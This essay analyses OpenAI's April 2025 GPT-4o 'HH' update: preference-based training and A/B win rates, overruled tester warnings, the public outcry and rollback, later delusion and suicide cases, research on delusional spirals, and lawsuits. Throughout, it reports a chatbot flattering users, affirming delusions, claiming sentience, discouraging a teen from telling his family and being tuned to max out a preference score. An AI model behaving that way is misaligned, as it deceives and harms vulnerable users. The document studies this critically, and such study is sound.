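OpenAI also tested the model with comparisons similar to those it had used in training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025, reports that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". OpenAI then ran similar comparisons to calculate a "win rate", an internal measure of how often users prefer a model. One person who worked on the model said that after training it to share users' preferences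 in these comparisons, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". The story's text also appears in a blog post, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025).

A high win rate is weak evidence that such a model is good, because the model was trained to achieve one. The story doesn't specify whether LUPO was used to make HH. It reports that engineers kept relying on such signals for later GPT-4o updates, and that some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

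About a year earlier, OpenAI had also seen signs that a model could become more popular without becoming more capable. According to Schechner and colleagues, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet when the company put one anonymously on Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, people seemed to love it. The voters may have had good reasons, since a model can get clearer or friendlier without getting better at science, but no one can tell from a vote whether the voter preferred those improvements or flattery.

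Testing several candidates and keeping the most popular one made the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose that five candidates vary equally and independently in quality and flattery, that both traits follow a bell curve, and that a candidate's popularity is the sum of the two. Even if nobody is trying to select for flattery, the most popular of the five will, on average, be 0.82 standard deviations above the average candidate in both quality and flattery. (A standard deviation measures how widely the candidates are spread.)

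If the trial is small enough that chance affects the results as much as the real differences between candidates do, both figures fall to 0.58. A bigger trial reduces the chance variation and brings them back toward 0.82, so under these assumptions it selects more strongly for both flattery and quality. Companies like to choose models this way because of the stronger selection for quality.

### Rare harm is hard to see in a small trial

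Suppose that OpenAI had tried to count harm in the A/B test as well as popularity. It would have needed a lot of people. Let p₁ be the share of users who have some serious problem with the old version and p₂ the share with the new one. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, a gap ten times smaller requires a trial roughly a hundred times larger.

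OpenAI hasn't published the size of its trial, so the example below is only an illustration. It uses 0.07% for p₁, which is the share of users active in a given week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as estimated in OpenAI's October post. That estimate came six months after the rollback, from a different model, and doesn't imply that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.

| Change to detect | Share of users affected | People needed in each group |
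|---|---|---|
| The rate doubles | 0.07% to 0.14% | about 33,600 |
| The rate rises by a tenth | 0.07% to 0.077% | about 2.35 million |

A company can easily run a trial that is big enough to show which model people like but much too small to show whether it harms them. About 4,900 side-by-side comparisons are enough to detect that users prefer one version 52% of the time. But a trial with 10,000 people in each group would have about 7 cases with the old version and 14 with a new one that doubled the rate, and it would miss that doubling about two times in three.

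The smaller increase would matter too. At 500 million weekly users, a rise of one tenth from 0.07% is 35,000 more people each week.

These calculations also assume that someone can tell exactly which users are affected. OpenAI notes in its October post that any method that catches a useful share of rare cases will also produce false positives. If an automatic detector found 90% of the true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then at a base rate of 0.07%, only about 6% of the people it flagged would be real cases. Detecting a doubling from the number of flags alone would take about 437,000 people in each group, 13 times as many as with a perfect detector. Having clinicians read the flagged conversations would reduce that number, but it would be slow and would mean reading people's most private messages.

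Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in April 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet looking through conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. So even in a trial with millions of people, OpenAI would have had no count of harm to compare.

A small A/B test had no realistic chance of showing an increase in psychosis, but flattery was common enough to detect. If the share of replies with undeserved praise rose from 10% to 15%, for example, a reviewer would need to check only about 680 replies from each version to notice. The trial's small size therefore looks like a less important fault than the failure to check for flattery. OpenAI could have detected it by having a person or another model read a few hundred replies and look for undeserved praise.

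### The testers' warning

OpenAI also tests its models by hand, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend a lot of time talking to each new model and judge whether its replies feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI acknowledges that this involves taste, and says it is meant to catch problems that automated evaluations or A/B tests might miss.

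OpenAI and the Times disagree about how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that some testers indicated that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A member of Model Behavior also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off. They report that it felt off because it pushed to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

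Both accounts could be true. The testers may have complained about tone in their formal feedback and talked about sycophancy on Slack, and OpenAI does say that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The employees, who spoke to the reporters months later, may also have remembered the warning as sharper than it was. But OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague, since overruling a vague warning is easier to forgive. Extravagant affirmation of users is sycophancy even if the testers used another word for it. Three people remember a channel on the subject, which is fairly good evidence that Model Behavior knew what was wrong with HH.

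Hullman doubts whether a company should rely on this kind of judgement. She thinks expert users may notice subtle changes better than benchmarks or crowds do, but she expects their sense of what is appropriate to shift over time and differ from person to person. She also questions whether their reactions are a good guide to how risky an update is. Lambert writes from experience that models often seem weird during development, and that it can be so hard to work out what exactly is off that testers start to doubt their own impressions.

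These are good reasons not to give testers an automatic veto, but weaker reasons to overrule a complaint as specific as the one the Times describes, because OpenAI could have checked it.

### The decision to launch

According to OpenAI, the evaluations and the A/B test were positive, and the only evidence against launching was the "subjective flags" of expert testers. It launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

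Hill and Valentino-DeVries give more weight to one of those signals, the rate at which people came back each day. In their Times account, HH's higher return rate was one of the two results that made it stand out, and "performance metrics won out over vibes". OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures but doesn't mention that HH brought people back more often.

OpenAI had not always cared about the return rate. Nick Turley, who led the update and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He called this "controversial at the time", because staff had until then focused on whether demonstrations impressed people, and some didn't see why it mattered if anyone used the product. Schechner and colleagues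 report that two years later staff could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards, and that the company touted the figures on Slack and in town-hall meetings. A person who worked on the model told them that training on user signals had produced "a 'wow' bump" in engagement.

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended the measure, telling the Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". The measure is reasonable up to a point, but it can't distinguish help from flattery, because people return for both.

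OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear whether heavy use caused these outcomes, because people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more. But the study gave OpenAI a reason to look into an increase in daily use before treating it as good news.

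The people who decided to release the update probably took ratings and return visits as two separate signs that the model was good, when a liking for flattery could have produced both. OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, seems incomplete because HH also did well on whether users came back the next day, which is a longer-term measure than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

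### Was it reasonable to approve the update?

Lambert is the most sympathetic of the outside critics. He estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals about capabilities, personality and users' reactions, and that nearly all of them indicated HH was better. Researchers and engineers learn to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He adds that these companies work with very incomplete information, and that "in some ways, it's impressive that things like this don't happen more often".

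In OpenAI's defense, the company also expected the update to be subtle, and it could return to an older version in about a day. Holding HH back would have delayed the improvements in mathematics and science, if they were real. And if OpenAI had withdrawn every candidate that somebody found slightly off, it might never have released anything.

How much weight the warning deserved depends on how often the testers were wrong. Suppose one update in five is bad, and testers object to nine out of ten bad updates. If they also object to half of the good ones, an update they object to has a 31% chance of being bad. If they object to only one good update in ten, the chance is 69%. OpenAI hasn't published its testers' record, and with only five major updates in a year, that record may be short. Even a 31% chance is high for a product with 500 million weekly users.

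Good A/B results should not have reduced that figure much. The testers complained that HH flattered people, and a flattering model would be expected to win a popularity test. The offline evaluations couldn't settle the question either, since none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI used the hands-on test to find problems the other checks might miss, but set its result aside because those checks hadn't found this one. Willison calls this the biggest miss of the episode. Lambert, though sympathetic, comes close to the same view. He quotes Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right", because a company is usually measuring the wrong thing.

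OpenAI also had more warning than its post implies. It wrote that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because it had seen less of that use a year earlier. But Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at the company, had become alarmed in 2020 about vulnerable people trusting its models, and had found that the models sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025 Altman had asked colleagues to look into strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. It is unclear whether the people who approved HH knew about any of this or connected it with the update.

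The weakest part of OpenAI's account is that it describes only two options, launching the update or withholding it because of a feeling. OpenAI could have waited a few days and compared HH with the version people were already using, either on a few hundred prompts that staff wrote from the Model Spec's examples or on the public tests. The results gave OpenAI reason to believe that HH was popular, but releasing it without checking the one specific complaint against it was a mistake even given what the company knew at the time. OpenAI has since promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when the A/B results look good.

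The public still does not know who made the decision. In July 2025 Georgetown Law asked who was accountable for authorizing the release, how HH had scored on the company's internal safety measures compared with earlier models, and what score it had needed. OpenAI has not answered these questions in its posts, but its internal records might contain the answers. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company on 12 June 2026 for documents on sycophancy and user retention.

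## What brought the problem to light within three days?

OpenAI's Model Behavior team thought HH felt off before its launch, but the company withdrew it only after a weekend in which thousands of people shared and mocked examples of the same fault. ChatGPT conversations are private, so the problem became widely known only because users published their own and other people recognized the same behavior.

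### How the complaint spread

Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery began before the April update. On 18 April the software engineer Craig Weiss wrote on X that ChatGPT was "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025). He was probably describing the March version, although it was already three weeks old, which doesn't fit well with "suddenly". OpenAI tested HH on a small number of users before the launch, and he may have been one of them, but this is a guess.

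A week later such posts drew large audiences. The audience figures below come from Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes.

| Date | Post | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Weiss's complaint on X | Not reported |
| 25 April | Altman's reply that GPT-4o "glazes too much" | 1.1 million views in three days |
| 26 April | X screenshot of a reply that began "BRO. YES. OH MY GOD." | 7,000 likes in a day |
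| 26 April | Reddit screenshot of GPT-4o being too conversational | 26,000 upvotes in two days |
| 27 April | Meme about GPT-4o's agreeableness, using a scene from the film *I, Robot* | 21,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | X screenshot of ChatGPT flattering a user who had objected to flattery | 18,000 likes in a day |
| 27 April | Altman's post calling the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" | 1.9 million views in a day |

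Well-known people in the industry joined the criticism. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023 while Altman was out of the job, wrote on Sunday night that companies gave their models "a mandate to be a people pleaser at all costs" and that this was dangerous. Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, shared a Reddit user's complaint on X and warned about manipulation. VentureBeat reported both posts on Monday.

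Shear and Delangue helped people see the model's tone as a safety problem rather than a joke, but OpenAI didn't need them to learn of the complaint. Altman had already replied to an ordinary user on Friday, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company decided by Sunday to go back to the March version. Most press coverage came after that decision. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April, when the rollback was largely over, that several journalists had already contacted him about what had become "a big story".

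### Why this fault was easy to see

The March version also flattered people and reached everyone who used ChatGPT's default model, and users could just as easily screenshot its replies. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for sycophancy "for months", and that he had already advised users to pretend their work was someone else's. Yet OpenAI left the March version in place for four weeks. In late April the flattery became much worse almost overnight, so the abruptness and size of the change probably mattered more than the conditions that already existed in March.

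Altman also drew attention to the update by posting on 25 April that the model's personality had changed. This gave users a reason to blame the update instead of their own prompts. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published no detailed changelog, so users had to work out for themselves what was different.

Because the release took only two days, users could compare their experience with everyone else's. In a small trial, someone who posted a strange reply might have heard that nobody else's ChatGPT did that, but after 25 April other users had probably seen something similar. Users didn't have to be experts to notice the problem. One X user reported that a non-technical sister had complained, without being asked, that ChatGPT was constantly validating her and that she now found it hard to trust.

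That "anymore" suggests she remembered a better version, and the Reddit user who said ChatGPT had historically been good at relationship advice seems to have remembered one too. But there is less evidence that memory mattered to the outcry as a whole, since most of the popular posts showed replies that were plainly absurd. Users could also compare GPT-4o with the six other OpenAI models that VentureBeat lists as available in ChatGPT at the time.

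A single screenshot was enough to show the problem because readers could recognize the flattery without knowing anything about the subject. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) describes a Reddit user who submitted a supposed draft of a school paper and received a reply that opened "Bro. This is incredible." If ChatGPT had given bad tax advice instead, most people who saw the screenshot wouldn't have noticed.

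Readers who doubted a screenshot could try a similar prompt themselves. Josh Whiton, who calls himself an AI philosopher, asked ChatGPT in deliberately misspelled and ungrammatical English to estimate his IQ, and it answered 130 to 145. Goedecke joked that GPT-4o would always answer 130 or 135. Only about 2% of people score 130 or higher, so if it gives everyone that answer, it is wrong about nearly all of them, which readers can recognize without taking an IQ test. However, neither man published a count of repeated trials. Specific replies were also harder to reproduce than the general tendency to flatter, as Del Valle's colleague at The Verge found with the message about stopping medication.

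Humor gave even people with no interest in AI safety a reason to share the examples. The writer Tim Urban posted that he had given "Sycophantic GPT" some chapters of his manuscript and now felt like Mark Twain. The *I, Robot* meme got more likes than either of the X screenshots in the table, although a website about memes would tend to pick funny posts. The joking also made it easier to treat the fault as an irritation. Altman first conceded that the model "glazes too much", and Del Valle pointed out that he hadn't otherwise addressed the worry that it could harm users.

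The slang word *glaze* already implied insincere praise before the update, so it suited ChatGPT well. Dictionary.com traces it to social media around 2021 and credits streamers on Twitch, a live video site, with spreading it. Merriam-Webster gives examples from January to March 2025, including a basketball fan's complaint that a team's announcers glaze even when the team is losing. The word probably helped the complaint about ChatGPT spread more than it helped people notice the problem, because some noticed it without using the word. The user Altman answered on 25 April had written "yes-man", and Altman introduced "glazes" in his reply. The X user who passed on the sister's complaint said that "glazing" was "not her language".

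### Why did trial users like a model that the public mocked?

In OpenAI's A/B test, people preferred HH's answers and came back to it more often. After the release, the company's "most vocal users hated it", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Both facts can be true even if the two groups had identical tastes. A trial measures averages, while an outcry depends on how many people are annoyed enough to post. Suppose that 1% of users strongly dislike a new version and most of the rest slightly prefer it. In a trial of 10,000 people, that 1% is 100 people, and the new version still gets the higher average rating. Among 500 million weekly users, it is 5 million, who can fill social media with complaints while the average rating stays high.

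There is some evidence for this explanation. OpenAI's Joanne Jang said in a Reddit question-and-answer session, reported by VentureBeat, that some users appreciated the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy*, an edition of a weekly AI newsletter, noted with concern that "lots of users seemed to like the sycophancy", though it gave no figures. Goedecke thought it plausible that the average user loved being validated, and warned that developers on Twitter weren't typical of ChatGPT's users. Goedecke's later post, *Advanced AI sycophancy*, recalled the "#keep4o" movement, which protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Those users were attached to other versions of the model, since HH had lasted only a few days, but their protest shows that some people could become loyal to a manner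 that others mocked.

Nolan wrote on 29 April that OpenAI had probably optimized for engagement and that this seemed to have backfired, because users were complaining. But complaints on X were poor evidence of what most users felt, and later reports that users in the trial returned more often suggest that the optimization had not backfired.

Users may also have complained partly because the flattery was clumsy. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Goedecke made the same argument about engineers who knew AI well, saying the flattery was too strong to convince them. Neither tested the idea, but it would explain why the same replies could please one person and repel another.

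In a comment that Nolan quotes, Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, guessed that users had tired of repeated flattery, which made this "a New Coke phenomenon". In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with a sweeter one that had done well in blind taste tests, but customers objected so strongly that the old recipe returned within months. One common explanation is that people liked a sip of the new drink but not a whole can. Piper thought flattering answers would probably win a side-by-side comparison, but that "when the flattery is ubiquitous, it's too much and users hate it".

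OpenAI gave the repetition theory some support on 29 April when it said it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices measure reactions to one reply at a time, but return visits can reflect experience over many replies. People in the trial came back more often after they had seen HH's manner, which is hard to explain if it quickly wore them out. The theory therefore holds only if the trial was too short for people to tire of the flattery, or if too few people tired of it to lower the average. The speed of the public reaction doesn't settle the matter, because complaints came within hours but many users had already been using the March version for four weeks.

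Another possible explanation, from the New Coke case, is that people resented losing something familiar. This fits April less well, since users had been complaining about the previous version too. It fits the later #keep4o protests much better.

Finally, people may value praise less when they see strangers receiving it too. Someone in a trial sees only their own conversations, and might take a compliment as a judgement of their work. After the launch, the same person could open Reddit and find similar compliments for jokes and nonsense. TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up* told readers that ChatGPT's enthusiasm wasn't reserved for their brilliant ideas. It is plausible that seeing others praised changed users' opinions of HH, but nobody has shown that it did. Weiss had complained that ChatGPT would validate everything he said, so at least one person noticed the indiscriminate praise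 from his own conversations.

A vocal minority is the best-supported explanation. Repetition and exposure to other people's praise are conjectures, though each may account for part of the gap. OpenAI could test the repetition theory by checking whether individual trial users rated HH lower as the trial went on, but it hasn't published that comparison or said how long the trial lasted.

### Did users really catch it?

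Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed the flattery before the launch, so users weren't the first to notice it. OpenAI also says it spent the two days after the rollout monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", so it might have found the problem without the outcry.

OpenAI's internal signals probably would not have revealed the problem by Monday. The company hasn't said what those signals were or whether any of them got worse. Ratings, preferences and usage had all favored HH in the trial and were unlikely to reverse over one weekend. OpenAI had no finished sycophancy test, and it wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress. The only signal it named was user feedback, which could include thumbs-down ratings and private messages as well as posts on X. But Altman had publicly accepted the complaint on Friday, before the two days of monitoring were over.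 "Caught by users" is therefore a fair description of why OpenAI withdrew the model so quickly, as long as it doesn't imply that nobody inside had seen the fault.

The outcry gave OpenAI stronger evidence than its testers had provided. The few specialists who found HH slightly off might have had unusual taste, but many users had now run into the same behavior with different prompts. The evidence was still messy. Entrepreneur illustrated the reaction to the update with three users' complaints, but Weiss's predated the update by a week, and one from the product executive Claire Vo was about GPT-4.1, a different OpenAI model. The posts showed that flattery was widespread, but not how often HH produced it or how much worse HH was than its predecessor.

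The public also gave the problem a catchier name, but that can't have helped the staff much if OpenAI's Model Behavior team was already discussing sycophancy before the release, as the Times reported.

The embarrassment may have mattered more. Before the launch, the visible downside was in holding back a model that trial users liked, but by Sunday keeping it was also embarrassing the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the episode an "embarrassing reputational stumble", and Turley recalled thinking on Monday, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly."

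The same posts provided the evidence and embarrassed OpenAI, so the two effects are difficult to separate. But OpenAI had kept the March version despite complaints, launched HH despite its testers' doubts, and left HH running on Friday after Altman agreed that it flattered too much. Knowing about the fault had not been enough to make the company act, and it reversed the update only after the ridicule had grown.

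## What harm continued after the rollback?

The rollback removed the replies that users had been mocking, but it restored a model that Altman had just criticized. His complaint on 27 April was about "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates, which included both HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, and GG, the late-March version it restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had improved in mathematics, science and coding, and that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

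Rolling back to GG made sense as an emergency measure because OpenAI had already run it for four weeks and knew roughly how it behaved. OpenAI published no sycophancy score for either version, so it is unclear how much less sycophantic GG was, but the milder public reaction to it suggests a large difference. GPT-4o then remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

The rollback also left HH's earlier replies unchanged. In July, Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed the people who received them. When someone continued an old conversation, those replies became part of GG's input, because a chatbot bases each reply on the preceding exchange. This could have led GG to continue some of HH's tone, though nobody has measured the effect.

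### What came before the April update, and what came after

Some of the most serious reported harm began before OpenAI released HH, and some before it released GG.

| Date | Event | ChatGPT's default model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Adam Raine first tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, according to his parents' lawsuit | An older GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | Altman and other executives receive puzzling emails from users | An older GPT-4o, then GG from 27 March |
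| 11 April 2025 | Raine dies | GG |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI finishes releasing HH | HH |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws HH | GG again |
| June 2025 | The New York Times reports on users' delusional spirals | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | GPT-5 |

The people who emailed in March described incredible conversations in which ChatGPT shed light on mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the messages alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". GG was available for only the last five days of that month, so most of the writers had probably been talking to an older version, unless most of the emails came in those five days.

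That same month, OpenAI and its partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

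Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). That was two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing HH, so the release can't have contributed to his death. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the lawsuit as quoted by Tech Policy Press. The Times reports that he first raised suicide with ChatGPT in March, but Fortune (2025) reports that the suit dates this to December. December is more likely, because the suit draws on his chat history.

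The Times reports that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged Raine from telling his family, and that its final messages gave him practical help. Fortune reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, six times as often. That ratio is hard to interpret because chatbots write longer messages than teenagers do, and some of the chatbot's mentions probably came in messages urging him to get help.

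Other cases became public after the rollback. ChatGPT told a young mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits and an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Georgetown Law's summary of the Times's June report also describes a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who formed a romantic relationship with the chatbot. He became increasingly erratic and died after charging at police with a knife.

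According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), such reports went from a few to a great many in the summer of 2025. The harm itself may not have peaked then, since a story published in June can describe conversations from April or earlier, and the first reports may have prompted other people to come forward.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o was still sycophantic after GPT-5 came out, so withdrawing HH hadn't removed the problem. They had an AI model play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, and graded the replies. GPT-4o showed about three times as much sycophancy, escalation and other harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. The simulated users were meant to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

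### How many people were affected?

By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The real number of crises is almost certainly higher, since these are only the cases that reporters could find. But the conversations didn't necessarily cause the crises. The figures also can't be used to estimate a death rate, because deaths are more likely to reach a newspaper than less serious crises.

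OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are far larger because they count possible warning signs. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, as the Times did.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

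The rows can't be added together because some users show more than one type of risk, according to OpenAI. The company also warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the results. The figures cover a single week. If the same people show signs every week, the number of people over a year is about the same, but if different people do, it is much larger.

The estimates date from after the switch to GPT-5 and include people who were already ill, so they don't measure harm from GG or HH. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 is more than 11,000 times the Times's count, and the number of people ChatGPT made worse could be almost anywhere between the two.

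Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That group is much larger than the number of people with visible symptoms in a given week, which makes it harder to treat the known cases as a few unusual people, although most of the group may never have trouble with a chatbot.

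### Inside the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't tell which model nine of the participants had used. The researchers defined 28 user and chatbot behaviors, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used an AI model to mark every message that showed one.

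According to the paper's introduction, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, while one of its charts shows more than 70%. The chart gives each participant equal weight, which may explain the gap. Both figures use a broad definition of sycophancy that includes summarizing what the user just said to show understanding, which a good therapist also does. A more telling figure is the 37.5% of the chatbots' messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One reply described a user's insight as "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

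Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide.

Conversations also continued more than twice as long after either side sent a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both talked longer and expressed more affection. The researchers report only a correlation.

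The sample is a bigger problem, because it included no comparison group of unharmed users. Many participants came from a support group, some had already appeared in news stories, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. If GPT-4o flattered everyone in 70% of its messages, the same rate among 19 people with delusions would not help explain why they became deluded. In a test sample, the AI's marking also matched the majority of human raters only 78% of the time. Two researchers checked all 81 messages that the AI had flagged as being about suicide and kept 69.

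### How much of this was sycophancy?

Sycophancy probably contributed to many of these cases, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of other factors. Some users were isolated or had existing illnesses. Chatbots claimed to be conscious, professed love and exaggerated their own abilities. Protections for people in crisis also weakened as conversations went on, which could do great harm even if the model never flattered anyone. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its systems had at times not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and said it was working to strengthen its safeguards in long conversations.

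Only a simulation isolates the effect of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes but doesn't realize that the chatbot is sycophantic. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened more often as sycophancy increased. The result supports the idea that flattery can cause delusions even in a rational person, but it can't show how often that happens to real people.

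A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, suggests why milder flattery could still be dangerous. Suppose a user thinks a false theory has a 10% chance of being right, and assumes that ChatGPT agrees with 70% of true ideas and 30% of false ones. Each agreement then multiplies the user's odds for the theory by 7/3, and each disagreement divides them by the same amount. Eight more agreements than disagreements raise the user's confidence from 10% to 99%.

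- If ChatGPT really agrees 90% of the time, this takes about 10 replies on average.
- If it agrees 60% of the time, it takes about 40.
- If it agrees with the false theory only 30% of the time, as the user assumes, confidence tends to fall.

The 60% chatbot would seem fairly balanced in a short chat, and nobody would post a screenshot. But some of Moore and colleagues' participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The example exaggerates the danger by assuming that the user treats every agreement as new evidence and never hears from anyone else. Still, a version much less embarrassing than HH may not have been much safer for the heaviest users.

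The April rollout offers a partial test with real people. Nearly all users moved from GG to HH and back within days, so if signs of delusion rose and then fell over those days, users' earlier health problems would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI wasn't looking for such signs at the time, but it could run its newer detectors on any conversations it still has. This test would probably miss harm that takes weeks to build up, and it would measure only how much worse HH was than GG. To measure GG's own effect, OpenAI would also need to compare GG with the version before it.

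### The lawsuits

Raine's parents filed their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) on 26 August 2025, accusing OpenAI and Altman of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims. Courthouse News calls it the first known wrongful death suit against the company. The parents blame GPT-4o in general and say OpenAI rushed it to market despite clear safety issues. They allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts.

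OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, the company argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also blamed his misuse of the platform (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The company said the complaint had quoted selectively from his chats (OpenAI, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, 2025). It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

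Both sides could be right about what ChatGPT wrote. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give terrible replies in between, which is roughly what the Times describes. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the cause, but ChatGPT could still have made things worse. The full transcripts could show what it told him, but not what he would have done without it.

Many more suits followed. By late February 2026, a California court had combined some of them into one proceeding, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked readers to reserve judgment while the facts emerged. The Tech Justice Law Project represents some of the plaintiffs, and its *Case Update* says the cases all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12 cases in the first group. The plaintiffs'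 motion discussed eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations with their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. If the allegation is true, the danger continued after that change.

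Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement. No public evidence so far establishes that OpenAI intended to do this.

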